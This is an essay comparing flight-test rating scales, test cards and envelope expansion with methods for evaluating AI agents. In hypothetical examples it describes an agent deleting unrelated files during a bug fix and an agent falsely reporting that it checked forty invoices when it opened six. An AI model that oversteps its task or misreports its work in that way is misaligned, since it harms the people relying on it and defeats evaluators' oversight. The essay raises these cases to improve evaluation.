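# Flight-test rating scales, test cards and envelope expansion as methods for evaluating AI agents

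## What flight testers rate, and what evaluators of AI agents have to judge

Flight testers fly an aircraft to a written plan to find out what it can do, whether it is safe, and whether ordinary crews can do their work in it. Much of the result comes from instruments, and the rest is the pilot's opinion. Over several decades, flight testers worked out how to collect that opinion in a form engineers could use as data. They set the task and the standard of performance before take-off, gave pilots a common rating scale, wrote out each flight step by step on cards, and approached dangerous conditions gradually from safe ones.

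People who evaluate AI agents also rely on expert opinion, especially where no program can check the work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. A flying agent controls an aircraft, while a software agent works on computers, for instance repairing a program or reconciling a company's accounts. It is an open question whether the flight testers' methods would improve evaluations of such agents.

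### Test pilots and flight test engineers

A test pilot flies set manoeuvres and reports what the aircraft did and how hard it was to control. NASA's *George Cooper*, a short biography of the pilot who devised the first widely used rating scale, describes the job as exacting work that needs an engineer's analytical mind as much as a pilot's nerve. Flight test engineers plan the flights, fit the instruments and work out what the data mean.

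During the Second World War, flight-test work was loosely divided, at least at the Ames laboratory in California. Ames belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. In *Memoirs of an Aeronautical Engineer*, Anderson (2002) recalls engineers who wired the recording instruments themselves, helped develop the film, read the traces and used them to plan the next flight. In three years of the war, Ames tested and reported on 56 types of aircraft.

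One of them was the P-51 Mustang. Several had broken their horizontal stabilisers while attempting slow rolls, and the engineers suspected that the aircraft could slew sideways in a hard rolling pull-out, snap into an unintended roll and overload the tail. Ames pilots flew nine modifications through 13 flight conditions to compare them. The combination of an extra fin along the spine, bulges on the rudder's trailing edge and a changed rudder tab worked best and, according to Anderson, nearly ended the failures. He would call this flight research, which in his terms explains what limits an aircraft's top speed, whereas flight testing establishes what that speed is.

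Test teams are more formal now. In NASA's account of a test day at its Armstrong centre in California, control room staff work from the same test cards as the crew. According to NASA's *Range Engineering*, research projects use the centre's control rooms to monitor safety and clear test points during flight. Test points are the planned conditions or manoeuvres at which the crew takes data.

### Why measurements could not replace the pilot

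Rating scales were developed to assess handling qualities, the characteristics of an aircraft that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can do a given task with it. In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) list influences beyond aerodynamics, including the cockpit displays, the weather and the pilot's stress, and note that testers cannot readily separate their effects.

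To rank aircraft designs, flight testers need pilots' opinions as well as measurements of how accurately each aircraft held its path, because pilots adapt. Cooper and Harper point out that a pilot can get much the same performance out of very different aircraft by working harder, which leaves him less attention for other duties or for planning ahead. Flight testers call this extra effort compensation. Suppose two airliners fly the same approach with the same small errors, but one pilot is talking to the tower while the other has stopped answering the radio. The second pilot's aircraft is plainly worse, though the recorded flight paths match.

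Tasks that are easy to measure also tend to leave out the distractions and stress of the real job. For example, engineers had worked hard to measure how steadily pilots could aim, for up to a minute at a time, at a target that flew straight. A fighter pilot's target is usually manoeuvring hard, and he needs a correct aim only long enough to fire. The pilot's effort was also difficult to measure. In some experiments, the total movement or force he put into the controls over a run matched his ratings well, but that measure is a good guide only if mental effort stays about the same from one aircraft to the next.

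In their 1984 lecture, *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, Harper and Cooper argue that pilots and engineers often disagree because they are talking about two different systems. The engineer sees the aircraft respond to a command, while the pilot also corrects that response, sees the effect and corrects again. This loop can behave quite differently from the aircraft alone. For example, a 150-millisecond delay in the pitch response goes almost unnoticed in aggressive manoeuvring but causes a substantial oscillation when the pilot tries to stop the nose on a chosen point. In experiments of the 1940s and 1950s, pilots reported that some very quick, well-damped aircraft were oscillatory, especially when tracking a target. Engineers had expected a faster pitch response always to be better, and they could explain the reports only by treating pilot and aircraft as one system.

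Both men had a stake in pilot ratings, and some of their case depends on the instruments available at the time. Their argument from adaptation is harder to answer, because instruments would have to measure the pilot's mental effort as well as record the aircraft better.

An aircraft can handle well and still be bad at its mission. The Brewster Buffalo, a Navy fighter that Ames tested in 1942, earned a satisfactory rating for its flying qualities, but according to Anderson it performed so poorly in its mission that it ranked among the ten worst military aircraft in the world.

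### From kneepad notes to the Cooper scale

In the 1920s, NACA's test pilots worked with a kneepad, a stopwatch and a spring balance for measuring control forces, and their written opinions were the data. Photographic recorders came later, along with the first attempts to compare pilots' opinions with measurements. For a 1936 NACA report, research pilots graded eight aircraft from A to D for "stiffness", their word for static stability. An A meant the stiffest aircraft, but a designer couldn't tell from the grade whether that much stiffness suited the aircraft's job.

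Communication between pilots and engineers was sometimes a bigger problem than the instruments. Harper and Cooper describe a contract test pilot who wouldn't show the engineers his kneepad notes and told them only what he thought the fix should be. The Wright brothers had avoided this problem because they were both pilots and engineers.

After the war the need for a common language grew. Manufacturers were trying swept, delta and straight wings for supersonic flight, some of them on aircraft without tails, and each layout brought new handling problems. Meanwhile, Ames and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo had each converted a wartime fighter into a variable-stability aircraft. Engineers could alter its responses between evaluations, so a pilot could judge many different "aircraft" in a single airframe. However, the laboratories used different scales and terms, and people interpreted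 the results differently. Pilots also unconsciously judged each aircraft against the ones they had flown before. Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* gives this bias as the reason for a standard system.

George Cooper flew fighters in the war, joined Ames in 1945 and became its chief test pilot. The scale he published in 1957 ran from 1, for an excellent aircraft, to 10, which he labelled "unprintable" and reserved for motions that might be too violent for the pilot to escape. Beside the numbers, he listed whether the pilot could accomplish the primary mission and whether he could land. Unlike the letters of 1936, every number referred to the aircraft's intended use, so the investigators had to define that use.

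Cooper and Robert Harper of the Cornell laboratory later described the scale's faults. Some of the middle numbers referred to emergencies, especially the failure of a stability augmenter (a device that steadies the aircraft automatically), so a reader could not always tell whether a pilot was rating the aircraft in working order or with a broken part. Cornell's rival scale dropped the emergencies and relied on bare adjectives, but it used "fair" for both 3 and 4 and "bad" for both 6 and 7. The choice matters most at those two points, because 3 was satisfactory and 4 was not, and 6 was acceptable and 7 was not. Cooper and Harper presented a joint revision in 1966. Critics reported that some of its words had different connotations in the United States, England and France, and the two men published the final Cooper-Harper scale, with its decision tree, in 1969.

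### How people evaluate AI agents

There are three common ways of evaluating an AI agent, and each has a blind spot that a test pilot would recognise.

In an automatically scored benchmark, the agent attempts a fixed set of tasks and a program checks the results. If the task is to fix a software bug, for example, the program runs a series of tests and gives the agent a point if they pass. The agent gets the same score even if it also deleted a folder of unrelated files, because nobody wrote a test for that.

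Grading by another model suits work that has no single right answer. A language model reads the agent's output, or a log of its actions, and marks it against written criteria. Suppose an agent reports that it compared forty invoices with the bank records but opened only six. A grading model that receives the report without the log cannot detect this, and may well give full marks for thoroughness.

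Human experts are slower and cost more, but they can notice things that nobody thought to put in the criteria. But an accountant who sees only a finished reconciliation may rightly judge it good without knowing that a supervisor had to correct the agent four times along the way. Those corrections are a serious concern for anyone who hopes to leave the agent unattended.

That last case resembles the airliner with the silent pilot, in that performance is acceptable but the result does not show the great effort someone put into it. But software can count an agent's steps, retries and running costs exactly, and a log can record every human correction, whereas Cooper and Harper had no comparable measure of a pilot's attention. The case for asking an expert to rate effort is weaker where an evaluator can count it.

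### Rating scales, test cards and envelope expansion

Flight testers use these methods together, but they do different jobs, and an evaluator of AI agents could adopt one without the others.

A rating scale turns an expert's judgement of a defined task into a number with a fixed meaning. Such a scale would be useful for AI agents only if different experts gave nearly the same number to the same performance, and if that number helped predict how the agent would do in real use.

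A test card is the page a crew follows in flight. It lists the set-up, the steps, the limits, the data to record and the conditions for stopping, but it contains no rating. An evaluator could write much the same page before a software agent starts work. The question is whether this makes results from different evaluators comparable and stops evaluators from changing the standard after they see what the agent did.

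Envelope expansion governs the order of tests. An aircraft's envelope is the range of conditions in which testers have shown that it operates safely. They enlarge it in small steps, starting from the safest condition, with a review before each step. This method assumes that behaviour at one step helps predict behaviour at the next. For aircraft, physics often supports that assumption, but not always. Wartime fighters in fast dives met sudden, heavy nose-down forces as the air over their wings reached the speed of sound. The assumption is much less secure for software agents, because their test conditions are harder to change in small steps. A tester can raise an aircraft's speed by ten knots, but there is no obvious small step between letting an agent read a database and letting it change one.

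### Operating and watching

A test pilot usually rates an aircraft while flying it, so he knows firsthand how much compensation he supplied. An evaluator of an AI agent usually watches the agent work or reads the log afterwards. This is roughly the position Harper and Cooper describe for the engineer, who sees the response but not the whole loop.

How much this matters depends on who counts as the pilot. If a person works alongside the agent, giving instructions, checking results and correcting mistakes, the person is in the pilot's position and the agent is in the aircraft's. The person's effort is compensation in nearly the original sense, and they can rate it from direct experience. If the agent works alone, it is the pilot, and no human has direct knowledge of how close it came to losing control of the task. Anyone who scores it is then giving an observer rating, whatever scale they use.

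Safety pilots who fly with AI agents are in a position between a test pilot's and an outside evaluator's. When Harper and Cooper gave their lecture, the US Air Force was planning a variable-stability fighter called VISTA. Decades later, that aircraft carried the AI agents of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with safety pilots on board who could disengage the agent and take control. Unlike people in a control room, a safety pilot feels every movement of the aircraft, but he makes none of the corrections while the agent is flying.

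One advantage of watching a run instead of flying it is that ten observers can grade the same recording, so any disagreement comes from their judging. Two test pilots who rate the same aircraft each have to fly it, and if their ratings differ, they may have judged differently or flown differently. Harper and Cooper warn that pilots in the same experiment sometimes end up performing different tasks. Figures for how well pilots agree therefore cannot simply be applied to people who grade AI agents, whose agreement could turn out better or worse.

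### The kinds of evidence available

No published trial appears to have compared evaluations of the same AI agents with and without flight testers' methods. The evidence is indirect and comes from several kinds of work that were not designed to be combined.

The oldest studies are rating experiments. Taylor and Iliff, in *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, collected pilots' ratings for a wide range of simplified aircraft characteristics in a simple simulator that did not move. Gedeon, in *The Statistical Treatment of Pilot Opinions on Flying Qualities*, surveyed experienced pilots with Cooper's scale to learn how reliable an average rating from a given number of opinions is. These experiments can measure how closely raters agree, but the raters are pilots and they are rating aircraft.

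Records of flight programs show which steps a team took with a flying agent and what happened, but not whether a less careful team would have done worse, because nobody flew that program. Analysts of incident reports can test whether a scale sensibly sorts real occasions when pilots had to step in for automation, though only those that somebody chose to report. Trust studies measure how pilots' confidence in an agent changes with experience, but that confidence can be misplaced. Expert grading trials, in which professionals mark an agent's work against the standards of their own field, come closest to what an evaluator of AI agents does, although the experts in these trials are nearly always watching the agent.

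## The Cooper-Harper scale and the rules for using it

A Cooper-Harper rating is a whole number from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). After flying a defined task, the pilot reaches a rating by answering up to three yes-or-no questions, arranged as a decision tree on the left side of the printed scale. AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research, adopted the scale as its standard and recommended it in its own edition of Cooper and Harper's report.

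The Cooper-Harper chart was originally a two-sided card with definitions of the key terms on the back, but over the years people stopped copying the back. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) gathers forty years of practice with the scale for the engineers of NASA's Orion spacecraft. Much of its advice concerns what a test team must settle before any pilot gives a rating.

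### Three questions

The pilot starts at the bottom of the decision tree, which asks whether the aircraft is controllable. If he would lose control at any point in the required operation, the rating is 10 and he stops there. The "required operation" is what the pilot must accomplish and the circumstances in which he must do it. Harper and Cooper give the example of a fighter that oscillates more and more violently as the pilot tries to correct it in air combat. The oscillation may stop when he abandons the manoeuvre, but the aircraft still gets a 10 because the required operation was combat. It also gets a 10 if he can keep control only by neglecting the rest of his job.

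The second question is whether the pilot can attain adequate performance with a tolerable workload. Adequate performance is a numerical standard that the team sets before the test. Workload includes both physical and mental effort, and only the pilot can say how much is tolerable. If the answer is no, the pilot rates the aircraft 7, 8 or 9, which means its deficiencies "require improvement". The pilot may still have finished the task, but too imprecisely or with too much effort to accept the aircraft for that use.

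The third question is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. Cooper and Harper count an aircraft as satisfactory if the pilot wouldn't ask anyone to change it, though it may not be perfect or even good. A pilot who answers yes gives a rating of 1, 2 or 3. Ratings of 4, 5 and 6 are for aircraft whose deficiencies "warrant" improvement but which the pilot can tolerate. Engineers often call ratings 1 to 3 Level 1, 4 to 6 Level 2 and 7 to 9 Level 3.

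Cooper and Harper had wanted to label the bands "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but dropped the words from the tree after years of objections. One incident shows why the words caused trouble. An airline pilot evaluating transport aircraft on the landing approach rated some of them 5 or 6, which meant they were usable by the scale's definitions. Speaking for his management, he then said his airline wouldn't accept anything worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper saw no contradiction, since a buyer also considers the price and the alternatives. Anyone who rates an AI agent would have to make the same distinction, because an agent may do a task adequately and still be a poor choice for a particular company.

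### The wording between neighbouring ratings

After answering the questions, the pilot has at most three ratings left to choose from. He picks one by comparing short descriptions of the aircraft and of the demands it makes on him.

| Rating | Aircraft characteristics | Demands on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent, highly desirable | Compensation not a factor for desired performance |
| 2 | Good, negligible deficiencies | Compensation not a factor for desired performance |
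| 3 | Fair, some mildly unpleasant deficiencies | Minimal compensation for desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying deficiencies | Moderate compensation for desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable deficiencies | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable deficiencies | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
| 7 | Major deficiencies | Adequate performance out of reach at the most compensation he can tolerate; control not in question |
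| 8 | Major deficiencies | Considerable compensation to keep control |
| 9 | Major deficiencies | Intense compensation to keep control |
| 10 | Major deficiencies | Loss of control during some part of the required operation |

The difference between adjacent ratings depends on the band. Ratings 1 to 3 differ mainly in their adjectives, because the pilot gets desired performance with little or no extra effort in all three. For ratings 4 to 6, he has to weigh how well he did against how much he compensated. For ratings 7 to 9, he has already rejected the aircraft for the task and is describing how much effort it took to stay in control. A 9 differs from a 10 only in that the pilot was still doing the task, though with intense effort.

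The chart doesn't cover every combination of performance and pilot compensation. For example, a pilot may get desired performance only by compensating a great deal. That is worse than a 4, but the description of a 5 mentions only adequate performance. Harper and Cooper intended a 5 in this case. They suggest that the pilot relax, aim only for adequate performance and notice how much effort it takes. If it takes much less than considerable compensation, they allow a 4½. They discourage ratings of 3½, 6½ and 9½ because each falls on the boundary set by one of the decision tree's three questions, so a pilot who gives such a rating has avoided answering that question.

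Some pilots look straight for the description that fits best and skip the decisions that determine the rating band, which is not what the tree's designers intended. Harper and Cooper recommend that the pilot go through the whole tree aloud each time, then explain why the two neighbouring ratings are wrong. An engineer who listens can tell whether a 5 reflects poor precision or hard work by the pilot. Bailey and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer displayed only the branch that the pilot's answers had led to. Experienced pilots disliked this because they could no longer compare wording across the scale. Bailey and colleagues also favour showing the full chart, although they report that working through the decisions makes ratings more consistent.

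### Why an aircraft has no rating of its own

A pilot rates an aircraft in one task under one set of conditions, so the common statement that an aircraft "is a 4" is incomplete. An aircraft with the 150-millisecond pitch delay, for example, could easily fall in one band for hard manoeuvring and in another for holding the nose on a point.

Wind and turbulence also affect ratings. Some experimenters used the same touchdown zone in all weather and found that the ratings got worse as the crosswind rose. Harper and Cooper say that only the environment had worsened, and that a team may reasonably enlarge the zone when the task becomes harder. However, engineers can't correct a smooth-air rating for rough air by adding a fixed number of points, because turbulence does more harm to an aircraft that already handles badly.

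Ratings of an aircraft's parts can't be combined into a rating of the whole aircraft either. A pilot might give a 4 in a simulator where he controls only pitch, and another 4 in one where he controls only roll. When he controls both at once, he has less attention for each, so the combined task might get a 4 or a much worse rating. Equipment failures also need separate ratings. The pilot rates the aircraft with, say, a broken pitch damper as though the damper would stay broken for the whole task, and someone else works out how often pitch dampers break.

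Bailey and colleagues conclude that a pilot should rate only what he flew, and that "the best extrapolation is no extrapolation". Harper and Cooper were less sure, because a simulator always leaves something out. If the pilot doesn't judge what the omission means for real flight, they asked, then who will, "and what are his credentials for doing so"? Evaluators who test a software agent in a copy of a company's systems also have to decide whether raters should extrapolate to the real systems. They have to decide before the test, or some raters will extrapolate and others won't.

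### Setting the task and the standards

The protocol of Bailey and colleagues begins with defining the task from the real mission, including its distractions and secondary jobs. The next step is to write two standards of performance, desired and adequate. They say a good standard must matter to the mission, depend on things the pilot can control, be visible to him as he flies, and be demanding enough to expose faults.

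Aerial refuelling shows how hard it can be to meet all these criteria at once. The purpose of the mission is to transfer fuel, but on a tanker with a boom, the boom operator makes the connection, so rating the receiving aircraft on that operator's skill would be unfair. Testers therefore use the receiver's position relative to the tanker, which its pilot can judge from the angles of the tanker's lights and markings.

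A task's difficulty depends on the precision it requires and the time it allows. If the team doesn't fix the closing speed in a refuelling test, a pilot whose aircraft has a fault may approach the tanker slowly, stay comfortably in control and never encounter the fault. Bailey and colleagues also want pilots to always aim for desired performance. A pilot who settles for adequate performance tends to handle the controls more gently, which can be enough to keep a bad characteristic from appearing.

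The performance limits are partly a matter of choice. In a sample briefing for a commercial transport's landing approach, published in 1969, Cooper and Harper required the pilot to stay within 50 feet of the desired path and 5 knots of the desired airspeed, then touch down within 50 feet of the runway's centreline at no more than 5 feet per second. The offset landing standards that Bailey and colleagues reproduce set the limit for adequate performance at 27 feet from the centreline. A landing 40 feet from the centreline would therefore meet the first limit but not the second. Readers who saw only the pilot's rating could not tell which standard applied.

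The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities*, a short reference for engineers, has a checklist with much the same requirements: criteria should be quantifiable, recordable and realistic, and tasks should be repeatable. Evaluators of software agents could adopt these requirements almost unchanged, since none of them is specific to aircraft.

### Familiarisation and the comment card

Before the formal evaluations, one experienced pilot tries out the tasks, the briefing and the standards. The team excludes his ratings from the data because he has helped to shape the test. Every other pilot gets the same briefing, preferably from the same engineers, and flies some practice runs. Practising on aircraft with good, bad and middling handling helps, especially for pilots who have spent their careers on one or two types and may not know how much better or worse handling can get.

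New evaluators also have to unlearn the habit of blaming themselves when a landing goes badly. They learned it because airlines and air forces train pilots to master whatever aircraft they are given. Harper and Cooper joke that only test pilots have "the luxury of blaming piloting difficulties on the aircraft." An evaluator is supposed to report any difficulty he had flying the aircraft without treating it as a mark against his flying.

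In a typical evaluation, the pilot makes one practice run and two runs for the record, and may ask for a third if the two differ. Other rules, meant to control bias, cover how many pilots to use, hiding the design from them, and secretly repeating some evaluations.

The comment card lists the points the pilot must cover each time he gives a rating. Engineers and pilots write it together and revise it after practice. The items in the sample briefing for the transport's approach were airspeed and flight-path control, pitch response, and workload. The pilot should address every item even when he has no complaints, because otherwise an analyst can't tell whether he found no fault or forgot to check. He records his comments in ordinary language during the run or straight afterwards. He describes what he saw and felt, and leaves it to the engineers to diagnose and fix any problems.

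Bailey and colleagues consider these comments the real data and the rating an abbreviation of them. A designer who has only the ratings would not know what to fix, since two pilots may both give a 5, one because the nose wandered and the other because the stick was too heavy. Comments can also reveal that the test went wrong, for instance when a pilot objects to the simulator's display rather than the aircraft. They tend to be longer when an aircraft handles badly.

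### Recording what the pilot did

Instruments record the pilot's performance, and engineers tell him the measured result before he rates the aircraft, so he doesn't have to guess whether he met the standard. His effort is harder to measure, and Bailey and colleagues call control movement an inherently flawed guide to it. When a control system responds late, pilots learn to make smaller inputs to avoid setting off an oscillation. The aircraft then looks easier to fly because the record shows less control movement, even though the pilot is working harder and giving it worse ratings.

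Evaluators who count a supervisor's corrections to a software agent can misread a drop in the count. The agent may have improved, or the supervisor may have lost patience and started doing the work himself.

To measure workload, Bailey and colleagues favour NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which the pilot marks six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It helps explain a rating by showing what kind of load the pilot felt. The flight test engineers' checklist also includes measuring compensation, but Bailey and colleagues found no validated measure of it, objective or subjective, so in practice evaluators have to rely on the pilot's own account.

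### One offset landing, from briefing to rating

In a lateral offset landing, the pilot approaches the runway on a path parallel to its centreline but 250 to 300 feet to one side. At 200 feet above the ground, he sidesteps to line up, and lands. On an ordinary 3-degree approach at 140 knots, he would have about 16 seconds from that point before reaching the runway. The sidestep forces him to make quick, accurate corrections in both pitch and roll close to the ground, which can expose faults that might stay hidden on a long straight approach, where he hardly has to touch the controls.

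Bailey and colleagues give these standards for the task:

| Measure | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance past the runway threshold | 1,000 to 1,500 ft | 750 to 2,250 ft |
| Distance from the centreline | Within 10 ft | Within 27 ft |
| Sink rate at touchdown | Under 4 ft per second | Under 7 ft per second |
| Pilot-induced oscillation | None | No limit stated |

A pilot-induced oscillation, or PIO, is an unwanted swinging of the aircraft that the pilot's corrections sustain. Without the last line of the table, a pilot could rock from side to side all the way down, happen to touch down in the right place and claim desired performance. Bailey and colleagues add that such a landing arguably shouldn't even count as adequate. Evaluators of software agents could write a similar clause, such as one that forbids unrelated deletions during a bug fix.

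Suppose a team uses this task to evaluate a new transport aircraft in light turbulence. The briefing covers the definitions, the standards and how briskly to make the sidestep, because a gentle correction can hide a fault that a sharp one would expose. A team still looking for faults would leave the technique open and ask the pilots to vary it. After a practice run, the pilot makes his first recorded landing, touching down 1,350 feet past the threshold and 6 feet left of the centreline, sinking at 3 feet per second. On the second, he touches down at 1,200 feet, 9 feet right, sinking at 3.5 feet per second. The engineer reads him these figures, which are all within the desired limits.

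The pilot now goes through the tree aloud. The aircraft was controllable throughout. He achieved better than adequate performance, and he could have kept up the workload on a normal working day. But he would not call the aircraft satisfactory, because it was slow to start and stop rolling. He had to begin and end each correction early, and he would want that fixed, which leaves ratings of 4, 5 and 6. He rejects 6 because his compensation was far from extensive, and chooses 4 over 5 because he reached the desired standard with only moderate effort. On the comment card he notes that the lag bothered him most when he rolled level over the centreline, and that pitch and airspeed gave him no trouble.

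### The same touchdown with a different rating

The first of those landings, at 1,350 feet, 6 feet left and 3 feet per second, could have led to different ratings depending on how hard the pilot had to work to achieve it. If the aircraft went where he pointed it and he hardly thought about the controls, he would give it a 1 or a 2, or a 3 if he had to allow for some mildly unpleasant trait. If he had to work continually, with more than "moderate" effort, he would give it a 5. If he judged that effort more than anyone should have to supply on a routine approach, he would answer no to the second question and give it a 7.

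He might also have rocked from side to side during the sidestep and steadied the aircraft just in time. That breaks the rule against PIO, so he can't claim desired performance or give a rating of 4 or better.

These landings are invented, but the ratings follow from the published rules. They also show that a good rating requires good touchdown figures, but that good figures don't guarantee one. A landing 11 feet from the centreline misses the desired standard by a foot, so on a strict reading it could not earn a 4, however easy it was. Cooper and Harper did expect the pilot to use some judgement about the cause of an occasional lapse, such as a gust. This flexibility is sensible when the pilot is experienced, but it makes the part of the rating that was supposed to be fixed in advance somewhat subjective again.

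### Why averages mislead

The Cooper-Harper scale is ordinal, so its numbers only rank handling quality. A 6 is worse than a 5 and a 5 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that the two steps are equal. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, so averages make sense. Cooper and Harper accepted that they could not prove their scale had equal steps, because they would have needed an independent measure of handling quality to compare it with.

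The scale's wording gives good reason to doubt that the steps between ratings are equal. An aircraft rated 3 rather than 2 has some mildly unpleasant traits, while a rating of 10 rather than 9 means that the pilot loses control. Averaging the ratings treats these two differences as equally harmful.

Suppose three pilots each give aircraft A a 5, while aircraft B gets 3, 3 and 8. A's average is 5 and B's is about 4.7, so B appears slightly better. If we relabel the four worst ratings, 7, 8, 9 and 10, as 10, 12, 14 and 16, their order stays the same, so an ordinal scale loses no information. But B's ratings become 3, 3 and 12, which average 6, and A now appears better. The comparison of averages depends on the spacing of the labels, which has no established meaning. The median, or middle rating, is 5 for A and 3 for B under either set of labels. But it doesn't reflect the 8, which came from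 the pilot the engineers most need to hear from, because he needed considerable compensation just to keep control of B.

Bailey and colleagues describe a case in which an average would have misled. In a 1981 program, some test aircraft rolled extremely abruptly in response to the stick. Pilots could achieve desired performance in them if they moved the controls smoothly and deliberately. Some pilots rated these aircraft 4 because they had to compensate only moderately. Others gave a 7 because they found the abruptness so objectionable that it needed fixing. If equal numbers of pilots gave each rating, the average would be 5½. That rating is for an aircraft that reaches only adequate performance, with considerable or extensive compensation, and none of the pilots had flown one like that.

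The 7s are hard to reconcile with the decision tree, although Bailey and colleagues defend both ratings as accurate for the aircraft. A pilot who gets desired performance can reach a 7 only by judging the workload intolerable, and these pilots seem to have decided first that the aircraft required improvement and then chosen a number to match. The pilots' comments show that the two groups felt the same abruptness but disagreed about how serious it was, which neither the average nor the separate ratings would show.

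In the late 1960s John McDonnell tried to find an interval scale underlying pilots' ratings, so that engineers could average them properly. Cooper replied that he wasn't convinced anyone needed one, and that he was worried about indiscriminate averaging. He wanted engineers to read the comments and find out why pilots differed. Others have since tried to tie each rating to a probability of losing control. Bailey and colleagues find that idea intuitive and useful for persuading managers, but they think it reads more into the ratings than an ordinal scale supports. They advise engineers who want statistics to use methods designed for ordinal data and small samples.

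The more recent *PIO and Handling Qualities Prediction Using the USAFTPS Bjorkman PIO Data Set* (2024) tries to explain part of the variation between pilots' ratings, because averaging them may hide the principles behind the pilots' responses. It hypothesizes that the difficulty a pilot has after an abrupt control movement depends on how long the resulting oscillation stays large enough to interfere with the task.

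The same caution would apply to experts who grade an AI agent on a ten-point scale. If half of them give it a 4 and half a 7, a published average of 5.5 hides their disagreement about whether the agent is usable.

### The pilot-induced oscillation scale

Other scales also sort a pilot's experience into ordered steps, and the narrowest is the pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) scale. Cooper and Harper included an early version, with six ranked descriptions, in their 1969 report and warned readers not to confuse its numbers with the main ratings. At 1 the pilot has no tendency to induce unwanted motions. At 2 these motions tend to appear when he manoeuvres abruptly or tries for tight control, but he can prevent them by technique. At 3 he can prevent them only by sacrificing performance or by considerable effort. At 4 oscillations develop, and he must control the aircraft less tightly or abandon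 the task to recover. At 5 the oscillations grow, and he must release the stick or hold it still. At 6 a disturbance or even normal control may cause a growing oscillation.

Test schools now teach the scale as a hierarchy of choices. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the scale is also ordinal, so a 6 doesn't mean twice the susceptibility of a 3.

In *Convolutional Neural Network for Detection and Quantification of Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, Paladini, Drewiacki and colleagues had ten pilots trained in flight testing use the scale in a simulator. Each pilot flew four versions of each of two pitch-tracking tasks in six simulated aircraft of increasing instability, for 480 runs in all. The pilots rated the least stable aircraft much more consistently than the most stable one. The least stable got a 6 in 58 of its 80 runs, while the most stable got 29 ratings of 1, 32 of 2, 16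 of 3 and 3 of 4. Part of the spread in the most stable aircraft's ratings comes from the different tasks and from how aggressively each pilot flew.

### The Bedford workload scale

Pilots use the Bedford scale to rate their workload, whatever its cause. Roscoe (1987), in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*, explains that test pilots at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, had sometimes mistakenly used the Cooper-Harper scale for this purpose. With their help, his group developed a replacement through much trial and error. The Bedford scale keeps the ten points and the three-question tree. Pilots say whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable and whether it was satisfactory without reduction.

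The descriptions refer to spare capacity, the attention a pilot has left for other jobs, such as answering the radio. At a rating of 3 he has enough for all desirable additional tasks, and at 6 he has so little that he can hardly attend to them. At 9 he has none and seriously doubts that he can keep going, and at 10 he has abandoned the task.

Roscoe warns that the Bedford scale isn't linear either, and that the ratings depend so much on personal experience that comparisons between pilots are invalid. He checked the ratings against heart rate, but the two agreed poorly for about one pilot in five.

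*Decision Tree Rating Scales for Workload Estimation* provides some evidence on whether the tree format is useful. It reports two simulator experiments on a workload version of the Cooper-Harper scale and five alternatives, including one without the tree and others with fifteen points. One alternative may have been more sensitive in one experiment, but its advantage depended on the task. The ten-point scale with the tree was consistently sensitive, and the researchers still recommended it for general use.

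Roscoe gives the example of an approach and landing trial in which both pilots rate their own workload at four points between 3,000 feet and the runway, and an experienced observer on the flight deck also rates each of them. He found the method most valuable for pilots who are hand-flying a demanding task or expect to take over at short notice. Ratings and heart rate were both less informative for pilots who only monitor. A safety pilot on board with an AI agent may be ready to take over at any moment, so their workload ratings may still be useful.

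## Experiments on how far pilots' ratings agree and what biases them

When several pilots rate the same aircraft, their ratings usually differ. Since the 1960s, researchers have measured by how much, mostly in simulators, where every pilot can fly the same aircraft in the same weather. The amount of disagreement varies widely between experiments. In one series of simulated ship landings, ratings typically fell within a point of their average, while in a series of simulated emergencies, test pilots rated a single task anywhere from 2 to 9.

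### Measures of agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree when they judge the same performance. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same grade, but this can be high by chance when nearly everything gets the same grade. If two examiners each passed 90 of 100 manoeuvres and picked their ten failures at random, they would still agree on about 82 (81 passes and one failure). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the examiners actually agree on 88 manoeuvres, kappa is (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.33.

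Ordinary kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, just as it does ratings of 4 and 9. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, which suits a ten-point scale better. Researchers who study handling qualities often report the standard deviation instead, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. The Cooper-Harper scale is ordinal, so the standard deviation is only a rough guide to how much pilots disagree.

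A given spread in pilots' ratings matters more when the aircraft are similar. Suppose pilots' ratings of any one aircraft have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the aircraft range from excellent to terrible, with a standard deviation of 2.5 between them, real differences account for 2.5² ÷ (2.5² + 0.8²), or 91%, of the total variance (the standard deviation squared). Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. If the aircraft are all mediocre and differ by only 0.8, the share drops to 50%, even though the pilots are just as consistent. The same graders could therefore be reliable enough to tell a good software agent from a bad one, but not to compare two versions of the same agent.

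### The NASA simulator survey

Some of the most detailed figures come from a survey by Taylor and Iliff, which NASA published in 1969. They had 18 pilots rate 22 sets of aircraft characteristics. The pilots had flown different mixes of fighters, bombers, transports, light aircraft and helicopters. The first three sets, one easy to control and two very hard, were only for orientation, so that each pilot knew the extremes before the main ratings. The pilots tried banks, turns and holding the wings level, and could add or repeat manoeuvres. They did not know which characteristics they were flying.

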